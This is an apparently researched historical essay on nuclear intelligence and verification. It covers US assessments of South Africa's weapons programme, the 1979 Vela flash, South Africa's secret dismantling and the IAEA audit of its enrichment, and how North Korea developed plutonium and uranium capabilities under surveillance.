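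In an assessment of 18 August 1977, the CIA and other agencies judged that outside pressure might postpone a South African test, but that in the long run it could only delay a bomb, not prevent one. The forecast proved correct, and Richelson counts it as a success. The analysts relied partly on technical evidence and partly on what they knew of the Afrikaner leaders, so the forecast did not depend on a source inside the programme. At the time, the South African government was assuring the United States privately, and the IAEA publicly, that it had no plans to make or test a nuclear device.

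### What the Americans worked out, and what they missed

By mid-1978 American agencies had put together a detailed case that South Africa was developing nuclear weapons. The CIA memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* set out the evidence and called it "circumstantial but persuasive".

Part of the case rested on the size of the Y-Plant. Aerial photographs taken during construction showed room for about 329 groups of enrichment equipment, far more than South Africa needed to prove that its process worked. But the plant was too small to fuel even one of the two reactors planned for Koeberg. Its size made most sense if its owners wanted a smaller amount of highly enriched uranium, but the country's only known user of that material, the Safari-1 research reactor, needed much less than the plant could make.

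The other part concerned a separately guarded group of buildings just south of the main complex at Pelindaba. They belonged to the AEB's Reactor Development Division, which officially researched a type of power reactor. The analysts noticed that the AEB's annual reports described too little of this research to explain all the new buildings, and that the site's layout suited hazardous experiments. They concluded that the division was probably developing weapons technology. They were right, as the division ran Building 5000, where the AEB later tested the uranium for its device.

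A third clue came from the air force, which had announced in 1976 that its Buccaneer jets were practising a technique normally used to drop nuclear weapons. The analysts treated this as an isolated piece of evidence, and it may have been no more than that, though Armscor eventually adapted the Buccaneer to carry its bombs.

The analysts admitted how little they knew about South Africa's progress: "We do not know precisely what their capabilities are, or how they got there." They also badly overestimated how much the Y-Plant could produce. They thought it could probably make several hundred kilograms of HEU a year if it ran for that purpose alone, and in another analysis the CIA estimated that it could make enough for "several nuclear devices per year". The plant made only about 400 kilograms in its whole working life, or less than one weapon's worth a year. At the rate the Americans expected,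 South Africa could have made the uranium for its entire arsenal in a year or two.

A later CIA estimate was much closer. In about January 1980 the agency judged that South Africa had probably built a test device by 1977, complete except for its uranium, and had since made enough HEU for "one or several devices". The AEB had one loaded device by then, which matches the low end of that range.

Armscor took over the programme in 1979 and moved the weapons work out of Pelindaba, the one place where analysts had learned to look for it. In March 1983 the CIA circulated *New Information on South Africa's Nuclear Program*, which Richelson thinks was almost certainly based on a human source. The source knew that scientists had been ordered to design gun-type, implosion and thermonuclear weapons, but most of this information was old. The CIA had no direct intelligence on anything that had happened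 in the weapons programme since the Kalahari affair. It believed that the uproar over the affair had halted development, but also that South Africa either had nuclear devices or had the parts to assemble them. In fact, development had continued, and Armscor had finished its prototype in 1982.

CIA analysts took a firmer line in *Trends in South Africa's Nuclear Security Policies and Programs* (1984). They believed South Africa had already stockpiled the components for several test devices or simple weapons, and thought it "reasonable to assume" that research had continued. They were about right on the uranium, since at its average output the Y-Plant would have made roughly 200 kilograms of HEU by then, enough for three or four weapons. But only two devices existed, and Armscor was still struggling with its safety defect. Nothing in the estimate suggests the Americans knew this. They could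 roughly estimate South Africa's uranium stock, but not whether its engineers could turn it into a bomb that was safe to carry.

Richelson's collection has no document between October 1984 and September 1991, and Armscor finished its four usable weapons in that gap. The CIA was still interested, and in April 1988 it was studying whether South Africa would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Armscor still expected foreign satellites to be watching the Kalahari. When the government asked in the mid-1980s how soon it could carry out a test, engineers built a shed over one of the old shafts to inspect it unseen, while the military held target practice nearby as cover. Some South African officials told Albright that foreign intelligence discovered the shed anyway, and that this frightened Western governments into pushing for a Cuban withdrawal from Angola. The officials had an obvious reason to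 believe that their bomb had worked as a bluff, and the documents now public do not support their account.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

A nuclear explosion in the air gives off a double flash of light, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect such explosions, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. The same signal had come from a nuclear test in more than forty earlier cases. American officials first assumed that this was another test, and many suspected South Africa. Richelson observes that they could suspect South Africa only because they knew so little about its programme.

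A scientific panel sponsored by the CIA then found that the flash was probably a nuclear test, but a larger one set up by the White House thought a test unlikely and suggested that an object had hit the satellite. The Defense Intelligence Agency and analysts at several nuclear laboratories also disagreed with the White House panel. Los Alamos, for example, considered a disturbance in the upper atmosphere that an observatory in Puerto Rico had recorded. According to History News Network's *South Atlantic Mystery Flash in September 1979 Raised Questions about Nuclear Test*, more evidence emerged in 1980, and a senior intelligence official called the White House study a "whitewash" shaped by political considerations.

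The case against South Africa was weaker than it looked. In 1990 the US government released parts of a CIA study from December 1979, and the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* reported that South Africa had almost certainly carried out the test. But the National Security Council had told the CIA to assume that the flash was a nuclear explosion. The agency then considered who might have been responsible, including Israel and the Soviet Union, and its conclusions were still secret in 2013.

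The inspectors' 1993 findings make a South African test very unlikely. The AEB did not have enough HEU to complete a device until November 1979, two months after the flash, and Kelley reports that the IAEA's study of the enrichment records supported this. When inspectors asked about the event, South African officials repeated, almost word for word, the oddly careful answer that South Africa had at no time used information from a nuclear test in its weapons programme. In private they said more plainly that South Africa had not conducted a test.

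That leaves Israel as the main suspect. Kelley wrote in 2020 that international opinion had settled on an Israeli test of some kind. The United States had never withdrawn its finding that the flash was something else, but Kelley cited recent studies of underwater sound and radioactive traces that contradict it. Whether South Africa helped is less certain. Gerhardt claimed in 1994 that the flash came from a joint operation called Phoenix, but said he had learned this through unofficial channels. Liberman (2004), in *Israel and the South African Bomb*, found firm evidence that the two countries cooperated on nuclear materials and delivery systems, but only circumstantial evidence that they cooperated on testing. The later sound and radioactivity studies strengthen the case that a bomb went off, but they cannot show whether South Africa helped.

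### How Armscor hid Circle

Circle stood in a hollow in the middle of Gerotek, a large site where Armscor tested vehicles at speed on tracks and slopes. Anyone looking at satellite photographs would have noticed Gerotek first, and its noise and traffic explained why people were coming and going. A sign at the turn-off to Circle read only "Workshop". The main building was plain and windowless, and an earth bank shielded it from a nearby road.

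The facility's managers wanted it to pass for a storage site from above, so most of the staff came by bus and a roof covered the parked cars. The managers refused to put sophisticated communications equipment on top of the building. They followed the orbits of the few observation satellites of the time and kept outdoor work to a minimum when one was due. They also turned down a staff request for a volleyball court.

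The nature of the work helped hide Circle as much as the disguise did. Circle received enriched uranium from Pelindaba, so it didn't need the huge halls or power supply of an enrichment plant. The staff was small, so few people could talk, and all of them needed a top-secret clearance, which was open only to native-born South Africans with no other citizenship. Armscor also made many parts in the building, so fewer suppliers could wonder what they were for. According to Albright, making parts in-house was one reason the engineers needed several years to refine and approve the design.

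The secret nearly got out when Circle's engineers began to study implosion. They asked questions of explosives experts at Somchem and published some papers. Two of the Somchem experts guessed what the work was for and began to speculate in public. Kelley writes that the government briefed them on the programme and then silenced them under the Official Secrets Act.

No public evidence shows that any foreign agency identified Circle, the weapons factory, before 1993. Richelson's list of the main American intelligence targets includes the AEB, the enrichment corporation, Pelindaba, the Y-Plant and the Kalahari site, but not Circle. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, Western intelligence told the IAEA about Building 5000, but Armscor had taken over the manufacture of weapons about ten years earlier. The agencies that helped the inspectors seem to have pointed them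 to the old site rather than to Circle. Somebody had also noticed an oddly shaped white truck, which turned out to be a mobile darkroom, at Pelindaba, at the Kalahari site and at the headquarters of Kentron, the contractor that ran Circle. Those sightings linked the nuclear programme to Circle's operator. Censored documents or Soviet files may yet show that someone found the factory itself.

### Ignorance or convenience?

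Richelson concluded that American intelligence "failed to penetrate the veil of secrecy" around the programme. But Dan Smith, who directed the Stockholm institute that published Kelley's study, wrote in its preface that the programme was secret but not "a very big secret", because most analysts in and out of government assumed that it existed. Kelley calls it "nominally secret". These views are compatible because Smith and Kelley are talking about the programme's existence, while Richelson is mostly concerned with its progress. Albright's history supports both, describing a programme that many people suspected and a production system that the government kept "extremely secret".

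South Africa also had a reason to let people suspect it had the bomb. Its strategy was to neither confirm nor deny this, and the bomb could only deter enemies who suspected it existed. Hints from officials encouraged that suspicion, whether or not they were deliberate. But the government had to keep the details secret. An enemy would have had much less to fear if it knew that South Africa had only one or two devices in the mid-1980s, and that neither was an approved weapon.

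The United States had its own reasons to keep quiet. Ronald Reagan's policy of "constructive engagement" aimed to influence the apartheid government through cooperation rather than broad sanctions. In their 1984 estimate, CIA analysts warned that any revelation that ended South Africa's "calculated ambiguity" would put Washington in an "awkward position", because it would strengthen the campaign for sanctions and disinvestment. The Carter administration had also been reluctant to raise the issue. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal*, American officials worried in 1977 that Israel and South Africa were cooperating on nuclear weapons. Israel's prime minister denied it but avoided questions about other kinds of nuclear cooperation, and Carter decided not to push. The Los Angeles Times reported that, as late as 1990, the United States had never said publicly that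 it believed South Africa could make nuclear weapons.

Convenience therefore largely explains why Washington did not say what it believed, but it cannot explain the gaps in what Washington knew. Analysts admitted in a top-secret memorandum in 1978 that they did not know how far South Africa had got, and in a secret document they had no need to protect the policy from the public. Policy may still have influenced which questions they asked and how hard they looked, as critics of the White House panel suspected in the case of the flash.

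Better intelligence might not have changed much, either. In September 1977, soon after the evidence from the Kalahari emerged, the Livermore analysts thought the United States had "few levers" to stop South Africa and worried that pressure would drive isolated states to help one another. Pressure in August had stopped the test preparations that satellites could see, and South Africa never tested a bomb, but the programme continued in a building that looked like a warehouse.

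## Why did South Africa disarm, and how was it checked?

South Africa's government first limited its own arsenal in September 1985, when it decided under President P. W. Botha to stop at seven gun-type weapons. It also ended work on plutonium weapons, but let engineers keep developing implosion and studying more advanced designs. According to ISIS, Botha had realised how far the programme's cost could rise.

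Stumpf, who later chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, said this decision may have been the first sign of a turnaround. Kelley thinks the government had already decided to end the programme once Armscor finished the seven weapons, and that de Klerk's reforms only partly explain why it ended. But the programme kept growing for the next four years. The Y-Plant went on making HEU, Armscor completed its four approved weapons, and the government paid for the new laboratories at Advena. Armscor planned to replace the seven weapons with improved ones by 2000. By early estimates, the uranium in the original seven would have been enough for 14 implosion weapons.

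### A secret dismantling

De Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered a study of how to dismantle the weapons and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He approved the plan in principle in November, and the Y-Plant closed on 1 February 1990. The IAEA's main report on the case, *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), dates his written order to 26 February. The order covered the six finished devices and the incomplete seventh.

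Dismantling began in July 1990. Armscor's engineers removed the HEU from the weapons, melted it down and sent it to Pelindaba at night. Soldiers patrolled the road at first, but Armscor withdrew them after local people began asking what was going on. At Circle, workers took down walls and broke up the concrete floor of the uranium workshop to remove every trace of contamination. An Armscor official told Albright that they wanted to be able to plausibly deny that the programme had existed.

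South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991, but the last HEU reached Pelindaba only on the night of 5 September. The safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. De Klerk later told parliament that South Africa had dismantled its weapons completely before it joined, which was not strictly true. The last of the uranium was late, and the gun barrels, other components and design drawings were still at Circle. Kelley writes that the weapons stayed intact there, without their HEU, until 1993, in case the government wanted to restart the programme, but ISIS says that the destruction of many parts began in 1992. On 17 March 1993, De Klerk ordered officials to destroy the documents, and a week later he announced to parliament that the weapons had existed.

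### Why give them up?

In that speech, de Klerk said the deterrent had become "not only superfluous but, in fact, an obstacle" to South Africa's foreign relations. In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) looked beyond this official explanation. He interviewed dozens of people who had worked on nuclear policy, and examined the influence of the country's security, the interests of the organisations involved, and international pressure.

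The military threat had receded. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed on a phased withdrawal of the Cuban troops, who had numbered 50,000 at their peak. The Berlin Wall fell in the same month that de Klerk approved the dismantling. South Africa had planned its nuclear strategy around a Soviet-backed attack, which was no longer likely. This explains why the government could do without the weapons, but not why it destroyed them, since Britain and France kept theirs when the Cold War ended.

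The government had a reason to go further because it wanted to end South Africa's isolation. In 1977 the country lost its seat on the IAEA's board to Egypt. The United States enriched uranium for the Koeberg reactors, then blocked its export but still demanded payment. Stumpf writes that the government saw no point in joining the treaty in the 1980s, because membership would bring few benefits without political reform at home. Membership offered much more once de Klerk's reforms were under way. The day after South Africa joined, the CIA's daily report carried *South Africa* (1991) beside an item on reactions to the lifting of American sanctions. The timing shows how quickly South Africa's position was changing, though it does not prove that there was a bargain.

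Few people inside the government defended the bomb. The armed forces did not object to losing it, and Kelley thinks they probably saw it as more of a liability than an asset. Scientists at the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) had grown discouraged after Armscor took over most of the weapons work, and the AEC stood to gain from renewed nuclear trade. These attitudes help explain why nobody stopped de Klerk, but not why he acted, since indifferent armed forces would also have let him keep the weapons.

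Cost explains the 1985 decision to give up plutonium better than the 1989 decision to disarm. Giving up plutonium saved the government the cost of a reactor to make it. But by 1989 the government had already paid for the weapons and almost finished Advena, and the programme took only a tiny fraction of the defence budget.

Another possible motive is that white leaders did not want a black majority government to inherit the bomb. The timing fits, since de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC the day after the Y-Plant closed, and the government destroyed most of the remaining documents about a year before the first democratic election. Neither de Klerk nor Stumpf gave this as a reason, though neither would have been likely to admit it. The next government did inherit the HEU, which is some evidence against this motive, but in February 1993 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy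 S. Africa Uranium* reported that de Klerk's government had asked the United States to buy it.

The end of the war and the wish to end isolation best explain the decision, and the approach of majority rule probably made it more urgent. Horton (1999) concludes in *Out of (South) Africa* that governments that want others to disarm must help them resolve their regional security concerns. Stumpf agrees, adding that outside pressure helps only up to a point. It is hard to generalise from South Africa because the war, the Cold War and apartheid were all ending within a few years of one another.

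### Reconstructing fifteen years of enrichment

On 30 October 1991 South Africa gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. It did not mention its former weapons, and the treaty did not require it to, because members only have to declare what they have when they join. Inspectors had to check that everything on the list was there. They also had to check that the list was complete, which was much harder.

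The list included a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. The AEC also used such metal to make fuel for the Safari-1 research reactor, so the metal alone did not prove a weapons programme. But an official told the Los Angeles Times that South Africa appeared to have enriched more than 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms) of uranium. The United States had supplied Safari-1 with about 100 kilograms in ten years, so at that rate the stock would have lasted more than three decades. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history by former inspectors, the team leader Demetrius Perricos recalls that nobody would make so much HEU just to fuel that reactor.

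To work out how much the Y-Plant had produced, the inspectors needed its records. Safeguards rules require a state to keep records for only five years, but the AEC had many going back to the mid-1970s. It first offered the plant's operating records, and when the inspectors said these were not enough, it added material accounts and electricity-use figures. The inspectors went through fifteen years of operations with hand calculators. They also took small samples of the documents to the FBI and other agencies abroad, which found that the age of the ink and paper matched the dates on the records. One inspector never doubted that the records were authentic, because he came to recognise the habits of individual record-keepers.

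The team made two main calculations. The first was a balance of uranium-235, in which it subtracted the amounts in the product, the waste and the known losses from the amount in the feed. A large remainder could mean that South Africa had hidden some HEU. But the AEC had never measured its waste carefully, because depleted uranium was worth little. The waste filled more than 270 cylinders, whose contents were not evenly mixed, and it held far more uranium-235 than the HEU did.

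The earlier figures for the Y-Plant show why this mattered. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent left 350 kilograms of waste. The product contained 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235, and the waste contained about 1.6 kilograms. If the plant made 400 kilograms of this product, the waste would hold almost 640 kilograms of uranium-235. A 10 per cent error in measuring the waste would amount to about 64 kilograms, more than enough for one bomb. The outside estimate of 731 kilograms of HEU, which was based on the waste, had a margin of error of 256 kilograms of uranium-235.

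For the second calculation, which depended less on the waste, the team used records of the cascade's electricity consumption, breakdowns and working stages to estimate how much HEU the plant could have made. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported that these records agreed with one another and with the declared production, but that the uranium-235 balance still showed an "apparent discrepancy". Inspectors greatly reduced the discrepancy after four more visits and a closer study of the plant's shutdowns. In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared HEU was consistent with both the feed and the plant's capacity, though this was a judgement about probabilities and did not account for every kilogram.

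### What Washington made of the gap

American intelligence agencies disagreed about the same declaration. The day after South Africa joined the treaty, CIA analysts wrote that it had probably not decided whether to declare all its HEU, and that it might keep some in weapon components. According to Richelson, the CIA director's Nonproliferation Center later doubted that the declaration was complete. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought it was too early to tell, because South Africa reportedly kept poor records and more information was still coming in.

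The inspectors praised the records as detailed. Both descriptions could be right, because the plant kept good operating logs but did not measure its waste well. The two offices seem to have disagreed about how to interpret the resulting uncertainty. They also had to judge de Klerk's intentions. In September 1991, INR listed reasons why his government might cooperate. In August 1992 it submitted a dissenting footnote to a draft by the Center's working group, and in September it complained that the Center had cut the parts explaining that the evidence could be read in different ways. That December, INR judged it very unlikely that South Africa was hiding HEU underground. It thought that if any undeclared HEU existed, South Africa had more probably sent it abroad.

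The American government publicly sided with the sceptics. In January 1993 the White House told Congress it had "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance, and the CIA's director, James Woolsey, repeated the concern in February. The controversy continued after de Klerk's announcement and the IAEA's findings. But Richelson knows of no evidence to have emerged since the change of government that the declaration was deceptive. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, points out that the Y-Plant's faults meant it produced less weapon-grade uranium than expected and a considerable amount of HEU enriched to below 90 per cent. Anyone who assumed the plant had worked as designed would therefore have expected a larger stock. INR's caution now looks justified, although nobody could have been sure of that in 1992.

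### Before and after the announcement

South Africa cooperated with the IAEA inspectors from the start, but before March 1993 it did not tell them the whole truth. In 1992 they asked to see Vastrap, the test site in the Kalahari, and found a corrugated metal building. The South Africans said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. It was almost certainly the shed that Armscor had put up over one of the test shafts. The IAEA reported no evidence that anyone had used the site to test nuclear explosives. This was accurate, because South Africa had never exploded a device there, but the IAEA did not report what the site was for.

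By then the government was under growing pressure to explain itself. The press had learned about the uranium through leaks, and in late 1992 the ANC stepped up its efforts to expose the programme. De Klerk acknowledged in his speech that the accusations were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign". Perricos says that if South Africa had not admitted to the weapons, the inspectors would have had to raise the matter themselves. They had good grounds for suspicion, but they could not work out from the uranium stock how many weapons Armscor had made or where, and the treaty did not oblige de Klerk to tell them. Stumpf says de Klerk had also waited because the government feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq and because of political strife at home.

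After the speech, the government let the team go anywhere in the former programme, though it would not discuss delivery systems or foreign suppliers. Inspectors compared records of the HEU sent to Armscor with records of what came back, and concluded that all of it had returned. They also spent about four days in a vault matching numbered bomb parts to the logbooks for each weapon. The logbooks were in Afrikaans, so Perricos brought a Norwegian colleague who had lived in Dutch-speaking Belgium. At an explosives range near Potchefstroom, inspectors found traces of HEU on a metal fragment, which was alarming because nobody should have used HEU there. The South Africans, who had not been told about the traces, explained that they had machined the parts on the same lathes as the bomb cores. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and concrete.

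This evidence supports South Africa's account well, but most of it no longer exists. Inspectors and their hosts burned truckloads of weapon records in the desert so that nobody could use them to build another bomb. The IAEA locked up its own detailed files without sharing them with member states, and in 2004 it could find almost none of them. Kelley writes that some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the next year. South Africa may still have other records. In *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, the archivist Harris reports signs that some escaped destruction, and wants the government to account for what it destroyed and what survives.

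The IAEA took until 2010 to reach its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. That material still includes highly enriched uranium (HEU), mostly left over from the weapons programme. South Africa has used some of it to run the Safari-1 research reactor and produce medical isotopes, but the exact amount remains classified, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019).

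## How did North Korea get the bomb while it was being watched?

American satellites photographed North Korea's main nuclear complex in the 1960s, while it was still being built. In 1984 American analysts warned that a reactor under construction there could make plutonium for weapons, and in 1992 international inspectors found that the government's account of its plutonium could not be true. North Korea still tested its first bomb in 2006. South Africa had hidden how far its programme had got, but outsiders could see much of North Korea's, which makes it puzzling that nobody stopped it.

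### From Soviet training to a home-built reactor

North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung, asked the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons soon after the Korean War ended in 1953, but Moscow refused, as Greenlees recounts in *North Korea's half century quest for nukes*. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Kim asked it to "share the nuclear secret", also without success, according to a history that Froscher (2019), a retired CIA analyst, cites in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*. Under an agreement of March 1956, however, the Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists at its institutes, and the two countries did joint research on peaceful nuclear technology.

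Building began at Yongbyon, 85 kilometres north of Pyongyang, between June 1963 and July 1964, according to analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, who studied declassified satellite photographs. The Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor for the site, and North Korea placed the reactor under safeguards in 1977.

North Korea built the reactor that mattered for the bomb itself. Construction began in 1979, and by 1986 the reactor was running, with a capacity of 5 megawatts of electricity, according to the IAEA. It closely resembled Calder Hall, a British reactor of 1956 that made both electricity and plutonium for weapons. The old design suited a poor and isolated country because it runs on natural uranium, which North Korea mines, and needs no enrichment plant. North Korea then started building two much larger reactors of the same type and, in about 1987, a reprocessing plant it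 called the Radiochemical Laboratory. American intelligence estimated that the small reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. The two large ones would have made about 275 kilograms a year.

Plants like these are hard to hide. A reactor typically turns only about 30 per cent of its heat into electricity, so one that generates 5 megawatts has to get rid of more than 10 megawatts of waste heat. Yongbyon's operators used a cooling tower, and anyone with a satellite could tell from the steam above it when the reactor was running. Reprocessing requires shielding that makes the building long and heavy. Dissolving the fuel also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap and can be detected downwind.

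### Seeing the reactor, guessing the purpose

Satellites could show what North Korea was building but not why. In April 1984 the CIA told policymakers that the new reactor could make significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium, but for the next seven years the agency would not say that North Korea wanted a bomb. A 1986 paper argued that the government was unlikely to put a mainly military reactor at a known research centre or open it to inspection. Another, in May 1988, found no evidence that North Korea was pursuing weapons but could not rule it out.

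Some of this caution was reasonable. Fuel for a reactor of the Calder Hall type has a magnesium-alloy casing that corrodes in water, so operators cannot leave it in a cooling pond indefinitely and eventually have to reprocess it. The reprocessing plant was therefore weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it looked. But CSIS has since used satellite images to date the first work at Punggye-ri, North Korea's nuclear test site, to 1985 or 1986, and a purely civilian programme would not need a test site.

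American agencies began to treat the weapons programme as a fact only in December 1991. Froscher, who led CIA analysis of foreign nuclear programmes, found no new technical evidence in the declassified papers that would explain the change. He suspects the discovery of Iraq's secret programme that year had made analysts afraid of underestimating another one. He also thinks the agencies' earlier caution made it easier for policymakers to ignore the problem.

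They had another excuse for ignoring it, because North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. It joined because the Soviet Union, under American pressure, had made membership a condition of selling it power reactors. Those reactors never arrived. The treaty gave North Korea eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement. The IAEA then sent it the wrong documents and allowed another eighteen months, but North Korea missed that deadline too. The agreement took effect only in April 1992, when the reactor had been running without inspection for about six years.

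The delay ended when relations briefly improved. The United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea in late 1991, and the *ROK-DPRK Joint Declaration of the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula* (1992) committed both Koreas to having no nuclear weapons, reprocessing plants or enrichment plants.

### The plutonium that did not match

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and plants. It also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from damaged fuel rods. North Korea maintained that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), a chapter from the agency's official history.

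Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from reprocessing. The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into heavier isotopes, so the mixture of isotopes shows how long the fuel was inside. Plutonium and waste from a single batch should match each other and the reactor's history. The plutonium also contains evidence of when it was separated. Reprocessing removes americium, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 slowly decays, so the amount present indicates how long ago the plutonium was separated.

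The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea's plutonium samples did not fit the declared history of the fuel, and that its waste samples matched neither the plutonium nor the claim of a single reprocessing operation. The agency concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times and so had more plutonium than it admitted, but the samples could not show how much more. Inspectors told the government they could not exclude additional plutonium in "grams or kilograms", a range that runs from a laboratory quantity to enough for a bomb.

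Measuring the rest of the waste might have settled the matter. American satellite images showed two structures at Yongbyon of the kind used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had left them out of its declaration and planted trees to disguise them. Inspectors briefly visited one in September 1992. They saw a one-storey building under military control, and later learned that it had a lower level that nobody had shown them. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the sites were military and objecting that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence.

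Inspectors in North Korea had only a few samples and were refused further access, while inspectors in South Africa at about the same time had fifteen years of operating records. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a "special inspection" in February 1993. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. In May the Security Council called on it to meet its obligations, with China and Pakistan abstaining. American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

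By then Washington was arguing about the missing plutonium. An American intelligence estimate of November 1993 reportedly gave a "better than even chance" that North Korea had already made one or two weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Three officials who worked on North Korea later complained that nobody could have known this and that the estimate mostly helped the administration's critics.

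### The crisis of 1994

In the spring of 1994 North Korea shut down the small reactor and began to unload its fuel. The IAEA asked it to remove the rods in a way that would let inspectors reconstruct the reactor's history, which might have shown whether North Korea had secretly replaced fuel before. The operators unloaded the rods hastily and in no useful order, which made this virtually impossible. Once reprocessed, the rods would also yield enough plutonium for four or five bombs.

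In June the United States asked the Security Council for sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. The Pentagon had drawn up a plan to destroy Yongbyon with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017). Ashton Carter, an official who worked on the plan, recalled in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) that planners were confident they could collapse the reactor and bury the plutonium inside.

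They were much less confident about what would follow an attack. Carter told PBS that the attack itself would have been surgical but the consequences "would be far from surgical", because North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces aimed at Seoul. A Pentagon estimate put American casualties at 52,000 in the first three months of a war, according to an Associated Press story cited in The Week's *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war*. South Korea's defence minister warned Perry that in another war "the country will be totally wiped out", according to a cable released by the National Security Archive (2014). Perry decided not to attack. Conventional artillery protected Yongbyon, since North Korea had at most one or two bombs at the time.

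The former American president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang that month and returned with an offer from Kim Il Sung to freeze the programme in return for talks. Carter (2002) wrote that American and South Korean forces would have won a war, but that Seoul would almost inevitably have been severely damaged. Kim died in July, and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States on 21 October 1994.

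### What the Agreed Framework promised and delivered

The United States agreed to replace North Korea's reactors with two light-water reactors. This is the usual type in power stations, and its plutonium is much less suitable for bombs. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the cost of about $4 billion.

| Promise | What happened by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its small reactor and reprocessing plant, and stops building the large reactors | It did so, with IAEA inspectors on site |
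| North Korea stores the fuel it unloaded in 1994 without reprocessing it | It did so, with help from an American team |
| North Korea accepts full inspection before key parts of the new reactors arrive | The project never got that far |
| North Korea takes steps to carry out the 1992 declaration, which banned enrichment plants | It worked on enrichment in secret |
| The United States arranges two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | The project fell years behind, and the consortium ended it in 2006 |
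| The United States arranges 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | Oil arrived until December 2002, though Congress disliked paying for it |
| Both sides reduce trade barriers and move towards full diplomatic relations | Progress was slow, and they never exchanged ambassadors |

The agreement postponed the dispute over North Korea's past nuclear activities by making the IAEA wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (December 2002) stated that the agency still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

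Inspectors could confirm the freeze at Yongbyon, but American intelligence had the harder job of finding unknown sites elsewhere. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had long predicted that North Korea would cheat, concluded that a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri was a copy of Yongbyon. After months of talks and 400,000 tons of food aid, North Korea let an American team in. The team found no reactor or reprocessing plant, and the tunnels were unsuitable for either. North Korea was cheating, as the DIA had predicted, but it was doing so with uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

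### The second route

A gas centrifuge separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas inside a rotating cylinder. South Africa's Y-Plant also spun the gas, but in cylinders that did not turn. A centrifuge plant uses little electricity, releases almost nothing into the air, and fits into an ordinary factory building. Most clues to a secret plant come from purchases, because the machines need special steels, magnets and bearings that few countries make.

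American agencies had seen reports of such purchases since the mid-1980s. In the late 1990s they learned that North Korea was getting centrifuge technology from Pakistan through the engineer A. Q. Khan's network, possibly in exchange for missiles. Robert Einhorn, then a State Department official, called the early evidence "very, very spotty". The evidence improved in 2002. *Uncovering North Korea Nuclear Programs* (Fleisch, 2003), a leaked National Security Agency staff newsletter, credits this to the agency's interception of North Korea's foreign communications, which it claims was the only source. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

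James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, had by then confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. They denied the accusation, and the next day a more senior official seemed to admit it, in words ambiguous enough for people to argue about ever since. What followed took about three months:

- On 14 November 2002 the American-led consortium announced that it would stop the oil shipments.
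- On 12 December North Korea said it would restart Yongbyon. Ten days later it cut the IAEA's seals, and it expelled the inspectors before the end of the year.
- On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since it had suspended its notice of 1993 with one day left to run, it argued that it did not have to wait another three months.

By the end of June North Korea had reprocessed the fuel rods from 1994, which gave it plutonium for four or five weapons. The United States had confronted it over a uranium plant that was not yet working and lost control of the existing plutonium.

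Arms Control Wonk (2007), a specialist blog, argued that officials had exaggerated the uranium programme, and quoted a reporter who could find nobody to "really defend the intelligence". For several years the critics seemed right, because no plant appeared.

In November 2010, North Korea showed a uranium enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes walking up to an observation window, expecting a few small cascades at most, and seeing more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows. His hosts said there were 2,000. The building, at Yongbyon, had been a disused fuel workshop when he visited it in 2008. Foreign governments had been photographing the complex for more than forty years, but Hecker wrote that the plant had gone undetected.

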